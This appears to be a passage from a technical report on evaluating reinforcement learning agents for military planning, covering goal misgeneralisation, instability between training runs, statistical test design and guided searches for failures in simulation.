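| Freeway: all cars stop, so crossing the road is trivial | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
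| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: player and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |

To check that the changes made the games no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (one passage gives 134) for 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, strongly on 11. They fell slightly in a game where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. Everyone played the variation last, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement, but it cannot explain the agents' scores.

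Every type of agent lost performance over the full set of variations, probably for reasons that differ from game to game. The Kangaroo player can earn points by punching monkeys or by reaching her child. Without the monkeys, people scored more but the agent scored zero, which suggests that it had learned to fight and not to rescue. In Boxing, a red player may be so unlike the training images that the network's output becomes arbitrary. An assurance team would reject both agents, but adding new colours to the training might fix the Boxing agent and would not help the Kangaroo agent.

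SCoBots and IMPALA did better. SCoBots, which choose actions by applying decision trees to a list of the objects on the screen, lost the least, about 20 per cent overall. Changes of colour had little effect on them or other object-based agents, but most changes to the rules of play still caused large drops. IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. That average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This makes comparisons between algorithms stable, but someone deciding whether to field an agent needs to know about the worst quarter.

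Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may explain its resilience. Its deeper network might be another reason, since that network also generalised better in CoinRun. Their paper gives conflicting descriptions of the network its PPO agent used, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

### Whether the Atari results apply to planning agents

The Army's agent received its observations as numbers, not images, so the colour failures have little bearing on it. In this respect it is closer to the object-based Atari agents, which still did badly when the rules of play changed. Blüml and colleagues caution that results from Atari's stylised games may not transfer to more realistic settings.

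*AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares wargames with the games researchers commonly use. Like wargames, Atari games have a running score and many levels, but the player usually controls one figure, sees the whole situation and faces opponents that follow simple scripts. StarCraft and Dota 2 are closer matches overall. None of the differences between Atari games and wargames makes overfitting less likely in a wargame, and hidden information and many units give an agent more cues to overfit to. Atari scores cannot be used to estimate how far performance would drop in a wargame.

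The strongest parallel is the scripted opponent. The Army's agent could have relied on Red's single plan in Tiger Claw as the Pong agent relies on the paddle. If Red's artillery always stands in the same place at the same hour, a policy can learn to strike there without learning to find artillery. In board games, the usual remedy is to train both sides together. Goodman and colleagues point out that this works less well in wargames, because the two sides have different forces and aims, and a policy learned for Blue is a poor model of Red. AlphaStar's developers trained it against a league of opponents so that no single style of play would shape it. A later section describes a harsher test, using opponents trained specifically to exploit an agent.

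Some overfitting is harmless. Goodman and colleagues note that nobody minds if a chess program cannot play on a smaller board. Similarly, an agent like Corbett's, which trains from scratch for each mission, does not need to handle other valleys. It does need to handle an enemy who behaves differently from the simulated one, because that can happen on the mission it trained for.

### Varied training and its limits

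The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the conditions of each training episode over a wide range. A drone might see different wall textures in every simulated flight, and a planning agent might face different weather and starting positions. A misleading cue that varies in this way no longer reliably indicates the right action, so the agent gets more reward by learning to use something else. The method works only for features that the developers thought to vary.

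Designers can also use regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tried several methods on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, including penalising large weights and blanking out random patches of the screen. All of them reduced overfitting, and randomly disturbing the agent's actions helped most. Combining three of the methods worked only slightly better than using one. Regularisation makes memorising levels harder, but it does not change where the coin is in them, so an agent can still learn to run to the right, a simple rule that fits all its training levels.

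Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, show how an agent can overfit to the program that generates its scenarios. They trained agents on four games with a new level in every episode and tested them on levels designed by people. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, one method raised the difficulty after each win and lowered it after each loss. Its agents won 57 per cent of hard generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. The generators could produce between $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels per game, depending on the difficulty, so there was no shortage of levels, but all of a game's generated levels came from the same program.

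The results were better in Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, where agents trained on generated levels scored about as well on human-designed ones. Whether varied training carries over thus depends on how closely the generated scenarios resemble those the agent will face. This is hard to check for a wargame because little is known about the distribution of future battles.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a more targeted approach, in which a second program looks for scenarios with high regret, meaning a large shortfall between the agent's return and the best return any policy could get there. If the agent runs for the corner instead of the cheese, the program can raise the agent's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, and the agent then trains on the cases it gets wrong. In theory, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of minimising the worst regret is also within $\varepsilon$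 of the best possible return under any mixture of the available scenarios. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than domain randomisation, though not always.

The guarantee covers only scenarios that the simulator can represent, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. For a brigade battle, the best achievable return is also unknown, so the program would have to estimate regret. The method is still attractive for planning because it directs limited simulator time to the scenarios that matter most.

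Varied training can help an agent handle unseen scenarios within a narrow task. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a single drone-racing policy that flew unseen tracks, in simulation and on real hardware, without further training. Its designers combined many parallel training tracks with regularisation and a system that switched tasks as the agent progressed. Goodman and colleagues judged in 2020 that deep reinforcement learning was unsuitable for completely unseen scenarios, which no longer holds in every case. But the tracks did not change in response to the drone, whereas an enemy commander would adapt to an agent's actions.

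Agents that learn inside world models have the same weakness. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found weak generalisation in Dreamer, a well-known agent of this type, and responded by giving it information about the conditions it was in. The paper varies physical conditions and the form of the observations separately to find out which prevents an agent from reusing what it has learned.

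Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, observe that researchers still usually test generalization by running agents in many unseen environments and counting successes. They propose learning a "certificate", a function that scores how far the agent still is from its goal. Its value must fall at every step of a successful demonstration and be negative in unsafe states. Testers then count the steps at which a new agent breaks these conditions. Agents with fewer violations solved more test tasks, and each violation marks a place where the agent went wrong.

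The method assumes that actions have no random effects and that the tasks form a regular series, such as driving a car from a start to a goal that both shift one unit to the left each time. A brigade battle meets neither condition. Progress in war is also less steady than in such tasks, since a good plan may begin with a withdrawal. Running many held-out scenarios therefore remains the practical choice for a planner.

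### A held-out test for a brigade planner

The test should hold out whole families of scenarios, because scenarios that differ from the training set only in their seeds would contain the same cues. The design below uses Tiger Claw as an example and draws on the features that Goodman and colleagues list for wargames.

| What to vary | Held-out change | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | A different valley; the same valley with the northern route blocked | A memorised route |
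| Red's plan | Several plans by officers who have not seen the agent; a Red force that stays put | Timing that depends on Red's usual moves |
| Objectives | New locations; an order to delay the enemy instead of seizing ground | Going to the usual place whatever the order |
| Forces | A Blue company missing at the start; unfamiliar Red equipment | A plan that depends on one unit |
| Information | Late reports from Blue units; fewer Red units in sensor range | Reliance on knowledge no command post has |
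| Chance | Rare events, such as the early loss of the scouts | A plan that works only when nothing goes wrong |

Testers should first change one feature at a time so that they can trace any drop in performance to its cause. They can then combine changes. They should include easier versions of the scenario as well as harder ones. If Blue does worse against a Red force that stays put, for example, added difficulty cannot explain the drop, and the policy was probably using Red's movements as a cue.

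People who did not build the training generator should write at least some of the held-out scenarios, for the reason Frogs illustrates. The scenarios must also be solvable. An experienced staff could show this by producing a good plan for each one, which would also give a standard for comparison.

A second baseline should behave like the agent that ran into coins by accident. For Tiger Claw, it could be a script that sends Blue along the northern route regardless of the objectives. If the trained agent does no better than this script after the objectives move, its victories are weak evidence that it can follow an order. The test oracle should therefore check whether Blue achieved the stated objective, as well as how many Red units it destroyed.

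A large number of battles can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand battles on ten maps test the agent's response to chance events quite thoroughly, but they provide only ten tests of whether it can handle a new map. Success on all ten would leave at least as much doubt about other maps as the Army's ten evaluation runs left about the northern route. Testers should report results for each scenario family separately and highlight the worst, since a strong average can include a family in which the agent always loses.

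A held-out set loses value once developers have seen the failures and retrained the agent to remove them, because those scenarios have become training data. Blüml and colleagues expect the same to happen to HackAtari as it becomes popular. A sensible precaution is to give developers one set for diagnosis and have an independent team keep another sealed until the agent is final. Even the sealed set covers only changes that its designers imagined, so a fielded agent would also need some way to detect unfamiliar situations.

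## Instability in training and in operation

A held-out test measures one trained agent. Rerunning the same training program with a new seed produces a different network, which may behave quite differently in the same scenarios. An agent's performance can also drift or collapse during a single training run. Even after training ends and the network is fixed, a tiny difference in the starting situation can lead to a very different episode.

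*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed separate measures for variation between training runs, over time within a run, and between repeated episodes of one fixed policy. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

### Variation between training runs

The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random actions the agent tries. An early success changes what the agent does next, and therefore the data it learns from, so two runs that begin almost identically can end with different policies.

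In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured the effect by training agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, using PPO and another actor-critic method, SAC. In a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed. The scores formed two clusters, and the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not include the cluster of failed runs.

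They recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the possible range of scores. Over 21 tasks, the gap averaged 29 per cent for PPO, 20 for SAC and 12 for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of the task. The gap never exceeded 5 per cent in their experiments with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Each score is an average over all of training, so a slow start lowers it, but the gaps were similar in the last 100,000 steps.

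TD-MPC looks less reliable when the tasks left out of the comparison are included. On 17 of 48 tasks, even its 95th percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Tanaka and Mahmood excluded such tasks because when all runs fail, their scores vary very little.

In tests, normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, narrowed the spread for PPO but generally left it unchanged or increased it for SAC. Developers therefore need to test such a remedy on the algorithm they use.

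Training settings affect an agent's performance, as do random seeds. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to defend a simulated company network of 13 computers. They compared the default settings with three variants, each changing one number: the learning rate, the discount factor, or PPO's limit on how far the policy may move in one round of updates. Each setting had 20 runs of 2.5 million steps, and final performance differed drastically. Agents with the default settings or the altered limit had levelled off by the end, but those with the altered learning rate or discount factor were still improving and varied more, so ranking the settings at that point partly measures how fast agents learn under each setting.

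The choice of reward can decide whether training succeeds. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to protect a simulated network of 50 computers, with 25 runs per reward. When the attacker moved first, a simple reward of 1 point for each step with no compromised computer produced the best possible policy in all 25 runs. Neither of the two more elaborate rewards, which subtracted points for every compromised computer, produced it in any run. Agents trained with those rewards left an average of 10 to 13 computers compromised, compared with 0.9 under the simple reward.

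The simple reward worked partly because every episode began with an uncompromised network, so the agent earned points from the start. An agent directing a brigade that must fight for hours to reach its objective would not earn these early points. Bates and colleagues do not claim that simple rewards are always better.

### How many runs to make, and what to report

Suppose one training run in ten produces a bad agent. The chance that $n$ independent runs all look good is $0.9^n$:

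$$0.9^{5} \approx 0.59, \qquad 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If 10 per cent of runs fail, a team that makes five runs will see no failures 59 per cent of the time. With twenty runs, it will still see none 12 per cent of the time, and it needs 29 runs to bring that below 5 per cent. Even at the pendulum task's failure rate of 30 per cent, five runs would all succeed about one time in six.

Most researchers do three to ten training runs, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). The main reason is the computation required, since five runs on each of 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of processor time. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on a shorter Atari test and found that reliably estimating the median score took 50 to 100 runs.

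*CRAX* (2026), which introduces a set of safety tasks for reinforcement learning, concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. It measured the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it should contain the true average in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The interval's half-width fell from about 90 per cent of the average score with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Stopping at five may be reasonable for estimating an average, but it does not help a team find the one bad agent in ten.

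Small samples can also make the interval misleading. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of interval from ten runs of a value-based agent, and four of them did not contain the true average, as estimated from 250 runs.

If eighteen of twenty training runs produce agents that score 90 and two produce agents that score 10, the common summaries of those scores differ.

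| Summary | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82 | The average run |
| 95% confidence interval | About 70 to 94 | Uncertainty about the mean |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | The middle half of the runs |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 10 | The average of the worst runs |

The interquartile mean hides both failures. The confidence interval does not reveal them either, and it would shrink with more runs even if a tenth of the agents were still bad. Conditional value at risk is the measure that exposes them. For a score $X$ and a chosen fraction $\alpha$, it is

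$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_\alpha\right]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of results fall at or below. In the example it rests on only two runs, so a team would need many more to estimate it well.

The same formula applies to repeated episodes of one trained agent, for which data are easier to collect. Bates and colleagues ran each finished policy for 1,000 episodes, and their results on the 13-computer network show why the worst cases need separate attention. Agents trained with the simple reward had slightly fewer compromised computers on average than agents trained with the simulator's standard reward (1.29 against 1.41), but more in the worst 5 per cent of cases (3.11 against 2.02). They also let the attacker disrupt the critical server more often (0.28 times per episode against 0.03), although they prevented far more intrusions elsewhere.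 These figures do not support the study's description of simple rewards as lowering risk, although its results on the 50-computer network do.

*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used both reliability measures and epidemic-specific measures to rank agents for epidemic control. Adding the reliability measures did not change which algorithm ranked first. Any faults in a score also affect the statistics that summarise it, so a team worried about improper behaviour should also count violations directly.

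### The 2026 review of security applications

McFadden and colleagues also reviewed how well researchers follow such practices when applying deep reinforcement learning to cyber security, including network defence, intrusion detection and the search for software flaws. They found 1,603 papers in searches in April and December 2025. They kept the 363 that came from leading venues or had more than ten citations a year, then selected the 66 whose main contribution was applying deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem.

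A pilot reading of 37 papers produced a list of 11 pitfalls. Two reviewers then checked each paper independently and marked every pitfall as present, partially present or absent. They initially agreed on 81.5 per cent of the judgements, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.712. They settled the rest by discussion and chose the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

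Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. That average includes partial cases. Adding up the review's percentages for fully present pitfalls alone gives an average of about three. The pitfalls most relevant to instability were among the commonest:

| Pitfall | Present | Partially present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of variance between runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
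| No demonstration that training had converged | 42.4% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Training settings not reported | 31.8% | 36.4% | 31.8% |

These figures describe only what the papers report, so an agent with no published training curve may still have converged, but a reader cannot tell. The selection favoured prominent work, so the lapses are not confined to obscure papers. The review covers network defence rather than military planning, but both involve an active opponent and hidden information.

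McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Five is a realistic minimum for publication but, as the one-in-ten example shows, too few to establish that training rarely goes wrong.

### Collapse during training

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, whereas in supervised learning the data usually stay the same. Each improvement in the agent's policy takes it into new situations and changes the returns that its critic must predict, so the network has to keep relearning.

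Value estimates add a second difficulty, because the target for each one contains another estimate, an arrangement that researchers call bootstrapping. Suppose a very simple network has one weight, $w$. It estimates the value of situation A as $w$ and the value of situation B, which always follows A, as $2w$. Neither situation ever brings a reward, so both true values are zero. With learning rate $\eta$, each update on the step from A to B gives

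$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\left[1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\right]$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight grows by 9.8 per cent per update, and after 100 updates it is more than 10,000 times its original value. Updates on what happens after B would bring the weight back down, but an agent that learns from another policy's experience may rarely make them. Shared weights, bootstrapping and learning from another policy's data can together make estimates grow without limit, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) takes its title from this combination.

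Designers reduce the risk by taking targets from a copy of the network that changes more slowly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues that inflated targets, noisy estimates that switch the chosen action, and a declining ability to learn interact, so separate fixes are not enough. It proposes controlling all three together.

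That declining ability to learn is known as loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* reports an experiment that used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, although its task had not changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they no longer contributed to its output.

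In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found similar collapses in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated walking and running tasks. At worst, the network gave the same nearly random mix of actions in every situation. PPO's limit on policy changes, which is meant to prevent sudden damage, became ineffective as the network deteriorated. This is probably because a deteriorating network represents different situations in almost the same way, so an update meant for one also changes the agent's behaviour in the others. Reusing each batch of data more times sped up the decline.

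Moalla and colleagues reduced the collapse by penalising rapid changes in the network's internal signals. In the ant study, the ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps when the researchers penalised large weights and used continual backpropagation, which resets a few of the least-used units during training. The weight penalty alone helped less because it made the weights too small for the agent to stick to good behaviour.

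*AltNet* (2025) lists dormant units and growing weights among the signs that accompany the loss but says that its precise cause is unknown, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) criticises existing remedies for leaving that question open. Developers therefore cannot safely assume that a remedy tested on a simulated ant will also work for an agent that plans brigade operations. They can at least detect a collapse by saving and testing copies of the network throughout training. Freezing the network before use prevents further decline, but an agent that continues learning in the field remains exposed to it.

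### Small differences that grow over an episode

A policy can be unstable in operation even after training has ended. Each action changes the next observation, which affects the next action, and this feedback can magnify a small initial difference. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the torso angle of a simulated walker by 0.0005 degrees. The simulator and the policy were both deterministic, but the walker's movements diverged significantly after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied widely.

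The standard measure of this effect is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. If two episodes start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart and their states are a distance $d_t$ apart after $t$ steps, the exponent is

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{d_0 \to 0} \frac{\ln d_t - \ln d_0}{t}$$

A positive value means the gap grows exponentially, roughly as $e^{\lambda_1 t}$, until it reaches the limits of the system. Young and Pugeault found positive values on the four more complex tasks for all three algorithms they tested. With no controller the exponent was zero, so they attribute the chaos to the agent's control. The comparison is imperfect because an uncontrolled walker falls over. Testing a hand-built controller that can also walk would show how much of the sensitivity comes from walking itself.

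To reduce the effect, they penalised the world-model agent Dreamer V3 whenever its predicted futures spread apart. The last column of the table uses their exponents to estimate how long a difference of 0.0001 takes to grow to 1.

| Task | Exponent: original → penalised | Steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 0.169 → 0.065 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 → 0.141 | 57 → 66 |
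| Cheetah, running | 0.034 → 0.028 | 273 → 325 |
| Cart and pole, swinging up | 0.015 → 0.024 | 618 → 392 |

The standing agent improved substantially, but the walking agent gained only about nine steps in an episode of 1,000, and the cart became more sensitive. Rewards stayed broadly similar, so a test that recorded only reward would have missed most of these changes.

Small changes in timing can also hurt performance. McFadden and colleagues trained one group of agents to defend a network in a simulator where the defender always moved first. These agents scored an average of −17.2 in that order, where zero is perfect, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed. Real attackers do not take turns, so developers should at least vary the order in training and testing.

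None of the work described here reports Lyapunov exponents for a brigade planner, and battles diverge through chance even when the policy is steady. To separate chance from instability in the policy, testers could run the same battle twice with identical random events, moving one company's starting position by ten metres in the second run. If the agent switches from a northern to a southern route, both plans may still win, but the staff should not treat the choice between them as strong advice.

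### What training runs show about a fielded agent

A headquarters would normally use one network with fixed weights, and variation between training runs does not measure that network's failure rate. If one run in ten is bad and the developers identify it, they will not deploy the bad agent. Twenty runs can also agree closely because all twenty agents learned the same mistake, such as running past the coin in CoinRun. To estimate the failure rate, testers must run the chosen network through many episodes from a suitable scenario distribution.

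An agent like Corbett's is an exception because it trains from scratch for each mission. If one training run in ten fails, about one mission in ten starts with a badly trained agent unless someone detects the failure. The six-hour limit on training leaves little time to train several agents and compare them.

Retraining an agent produces a new network that may behave differently from the old one, even if the developers change only the random seed. Test results for the old network therefore do not carry over, and the update needs fresh approval. If earlier training runs gave consistent results, the update is more likely to succeed, but the new network still needs to be tested.

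Variation between runs also affects how far to trust published results. Park and colleagues describe one two-week training run for the Army's "AI associate". Twenty such runs would take 40 weeks on the same computer. Officers can still judge whether the northern route is a good plan without knowing how often training would find it again. But a single run is little evidence that the method would reliably find good plans for other operations.

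Selecting the best of many agents creates another bias. Suppose twenty agents each have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and testers give each one 50 battles. The best of them will typically win about 90 per cent through luck alone. Agarwal and colleagues found a related distortion in published Atari results. The algorithm CURL appeared better than DER because CURL's developers had reported the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. A sealed set of test scenarios guards against this bias too, as long as developers choose the agent before anyone opens the set.

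## Searching simulations for failures

A few dozen held-out scenarios can reveal a common fault, but an agent that fails once in ten thousand battles will almost certainly pass them all. To find rare failures, testers run the chosen network through a very large number of simulated episodes, or use a search program to look for the episodes in which it is most likely to fail. Either way, they need a test oracle to judge each run.

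### What counts as a failure

The agent's own reward is the most convenient oracle because the simulator already computes it, but it is a poor one. In the OpSim reward that Goecks and colleagues used, destroying a Red unit added 1 point and losing a Blue unit subtracted 1 point, which is why their simulated commander would sacrifice units for a higher final score. Ignoring the smaller terms for damage and distance, a battle in which Blue destroys ten units and loses one scores 9, while a battle in which it destroys eight and loses none scores 8. An oracle based only on the score ranks the first battle higher. A commander ordered to break through regardless of losses might agree with that ranking, but one ordered to preserve the force would not, and the reward is the same under both orders.

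A heavier penalty for losses can cause the opposite problem. Park and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for enemy losses and penalised for its own may learn to avoid engagements.

*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) separates functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns less reward than it should. A self-driving car that ignores a stop sign to arrive sooner commits a functional fault and earns more reward for it. Most improper behaviour in a military planner is also a functional fault, so testers need a test oracle that does not depend on the reward.

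The most direct alternative is a list of rules that a program can check against the record of each run. For Tiger Claw, the rules might forbid artillery fire into a protected area, require Blue to hold the ordered objective by the deadline, and flag any company that falls below half strength unless the order accepts such losses. Someone who understands the commander's intent has to write the rules, but staff officers seldom write down what they take for granted, and the program checks only what is on the list.

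Testers can also compare the agent with a planner they already trust. In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021) trained an agent to bring a high-speed vehicle down from an altitude of 30 kilometres to level flight at 3 kilometres as fast as possible. The agent's path was close to one computed with optimal control theory. But when they varied the starting altitude beyond the training range, the agent succeeded every time only within a 5 per cent variation.

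Nobody can compute the optimal plan for a brigade battle, but testers could compare the agent with OpSim's built-in commander, which follows doctrinal rules. They could run each in the same scenario with the same seed and flag every battle in which the agent did much worse. If both lose, the scenario may be unwinnable. The comparison will miss any fault the two share.

Metamorphic testing doesn't require the tester to know the correct answer. It checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same total when the numbers are swapped. It also describes DeepRoad, which added rain or snow to road images and checked whether a driving network's output stayed the same.

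A useful relation for testing a planner is that making the task easier should not make the result worse. If testers remove a Red company or give Blue an extra hour, Blue should win at least as often as before. Agents sometimes break this relation. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which an agent could succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. Because chance affects every battle, testers should compare success rates over hundreds of seeds rather than single pairs of runs. They should also keep the explicit rules, because an agent that loses both versions of a battle still satisfies the relation.

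### How many random runs are enough

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw scenarios at random and count. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs pass is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the rate is below $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, testers need this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

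| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time at 270 runs in 3 seconds | Time at 30 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 33 seconds | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Under 6 minutes | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 55 minutes | 104 days |

The third column uses the speed that Park and colleagues report for OpSim when it plays out prepared plans. At the pace of the Army's two-week training run, in which a learning agent chose every action, 29,956 battles would take about ten hours. Testing should be faster than training because the network no longer needs updating, but the six-minute figure is probably optimistic.

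These numbers assume that no run fails. If one run fails, testers need about 47,400 runs in total to support the same claim about a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developers then retrain the agent to fix the fault, the count starts again from zero.

The bound holds only for the simulator and the scenario distribution that produced the runs. For example, an agent might always lose when the river floods, in a simulator where floods occur in one battle in 20,000. Its failure rate in the simulator could be below 1 in 10,000, and it would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing all 29,956 runs. In a rainy season with floods on one day in ten, it would fail a tenth of its missions. The bound also doesn't cover failures caused by unfamiliar terrain or by anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

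Random testing soon becomes impractical when the simulator is slow and failures are very rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. The maker would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it was worth selling.

### Guided search

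Random testing spends nearly all its runs on episodes that a good agent handles well. Guided methods choose more dangerous episodes, using what the testers already know about the agent or learn during testing.

When a disturbance occurs can matter as much as the starting situation. The descending vehicle that Raz and colleagues tested withstood moderate pushes during its first 20 seconds of flight but could not recover from a push between the 25th and 30th seconds. Adaptive stress testing, a method from research on aircraft collision avoidance, automates the search for such moments. A second learning program controls the disturbances at each step, such as a gust, a sensor error or a late message. It earns reward when the agent fails and loses reward for every improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the most likely path to a failure. A failure that needs one ordinary delay is more useful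 to engineers than one that needs ten rare events. However, the method requires a probability for each disturbance, and any probability assigned to an enemy's decision is close to a guess.

Most of the other methods choose only the starting configuration and then let the episode run. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 random tests would have had a more than 5 per cent chance of finding no falls.

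A program could learn to predict which starting positions lead to a fall, but it needs examples, and the finished agent supplies almost none. Uesato and colleagues took the examples from weaker versions of the same agent, earlier in its training, when it fell more often. The method has three steps:

1. During training, record the starting position of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent fell.
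2. Train a network on these records to estimate $f(x)$, the probability of failure from starting position $x$.
3. Draw a batch of random positions, run the agent only from the one with the highest estimate, and repeat with new batches until it fails.

Across five humanoid agents, the search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. In a driving simulator, the search needed a median of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. A cruder method, which re-ran situations in which the agent had failed during training, needed about 10,000 episodes on the humanoid and never found a failure for one of the five agents.

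The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. That is plausible for a robot keeping its balance, but less so for a planner that changes strategy during training. The Army agent's northern route appeared late, so defeats from its first 400,000 battles would give little information about how that route can fail.

INDAGO, a later system, added a search to the same idea. It trains a classifier on the configurations and outcomes in the training log, then looks for configurations with the highest predicted chance of failure. The search can start from a recorded failure and adjust it step by step, or combine several into new configurations. Researchers call a learned predictor like this classifier a surrogate model, because it stands in for runs of the full simulator, which take more computation. *FairTest* (2026), a paper on testing groups of agents,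 reports that INDAGO detected 50 per cent more failures than the previous best method. A successor, INDAGO-NEXUS, also searches for failures that differ from one another.

Breeding configurations is an example of genetic search. Mazouni and colleagues describe a program that creates new test cases by combining and mutating old ones, runs the agent on each, saves the cases where the agent fails, and keeps the most promising of the rest as parents for the next round. The main design choice is the fitness score, which determines which cases are promising. Zolfagharian's system, STARLA, looks for whole episodes that contain functional faults. It groups similar states by the agent's own value estimates. Lin and colleagues explain that it then uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the sequence of groups whether the episode will fail. STARLA therefore needs access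 to these internal estimates, which a contractor may not want to hand over.

### Fuzzing and its replication

Fuzzing is an old technique for finding software bugs by feeding a program random inputs and altering the ones that produce interesting results. MDPFuzz, published in 2022, adapted it to agents and needs no access to their internals. It first runs the agent from a pool of random starting states. It measures each state's sensitivity, which is how much the agent's total reward changes when the state changes slightly, and alters the most sensitive states most often. If an altered state makes the agent fail, MDPFuzz saves it. Otherwise, it adds the altered state to the pool if the agent earned less reward than it did from the original state, or went through an unfamiliar sequence of situations. MDPFuzz measures familiarity, or coverage, with a statistical model of all the sequences recorded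 so far.

The original MDPFuzz paper reported that this coverage measure helped find more faults. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) checked the claim and found serious bugs in the original code. In one of the four test problems, the program had filled its pool with the final states of episodes instead of the starting ones, so many tests began where an earlier episode had ended. With the bugs fixed, a version without the coverage measure beat the full version on three of the four problems.

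They then rewrote both versions of the fuzzer from the published description and ran each for 5,000 tests on seven problems. Both found more faults than random testing on six of the seven. The version without the coverage measure always found at least as many faults as the version with it, and 175 per cent more on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem. Computing coverage also more than doubled the total time on every problem except a driving simulator with slow episodes.

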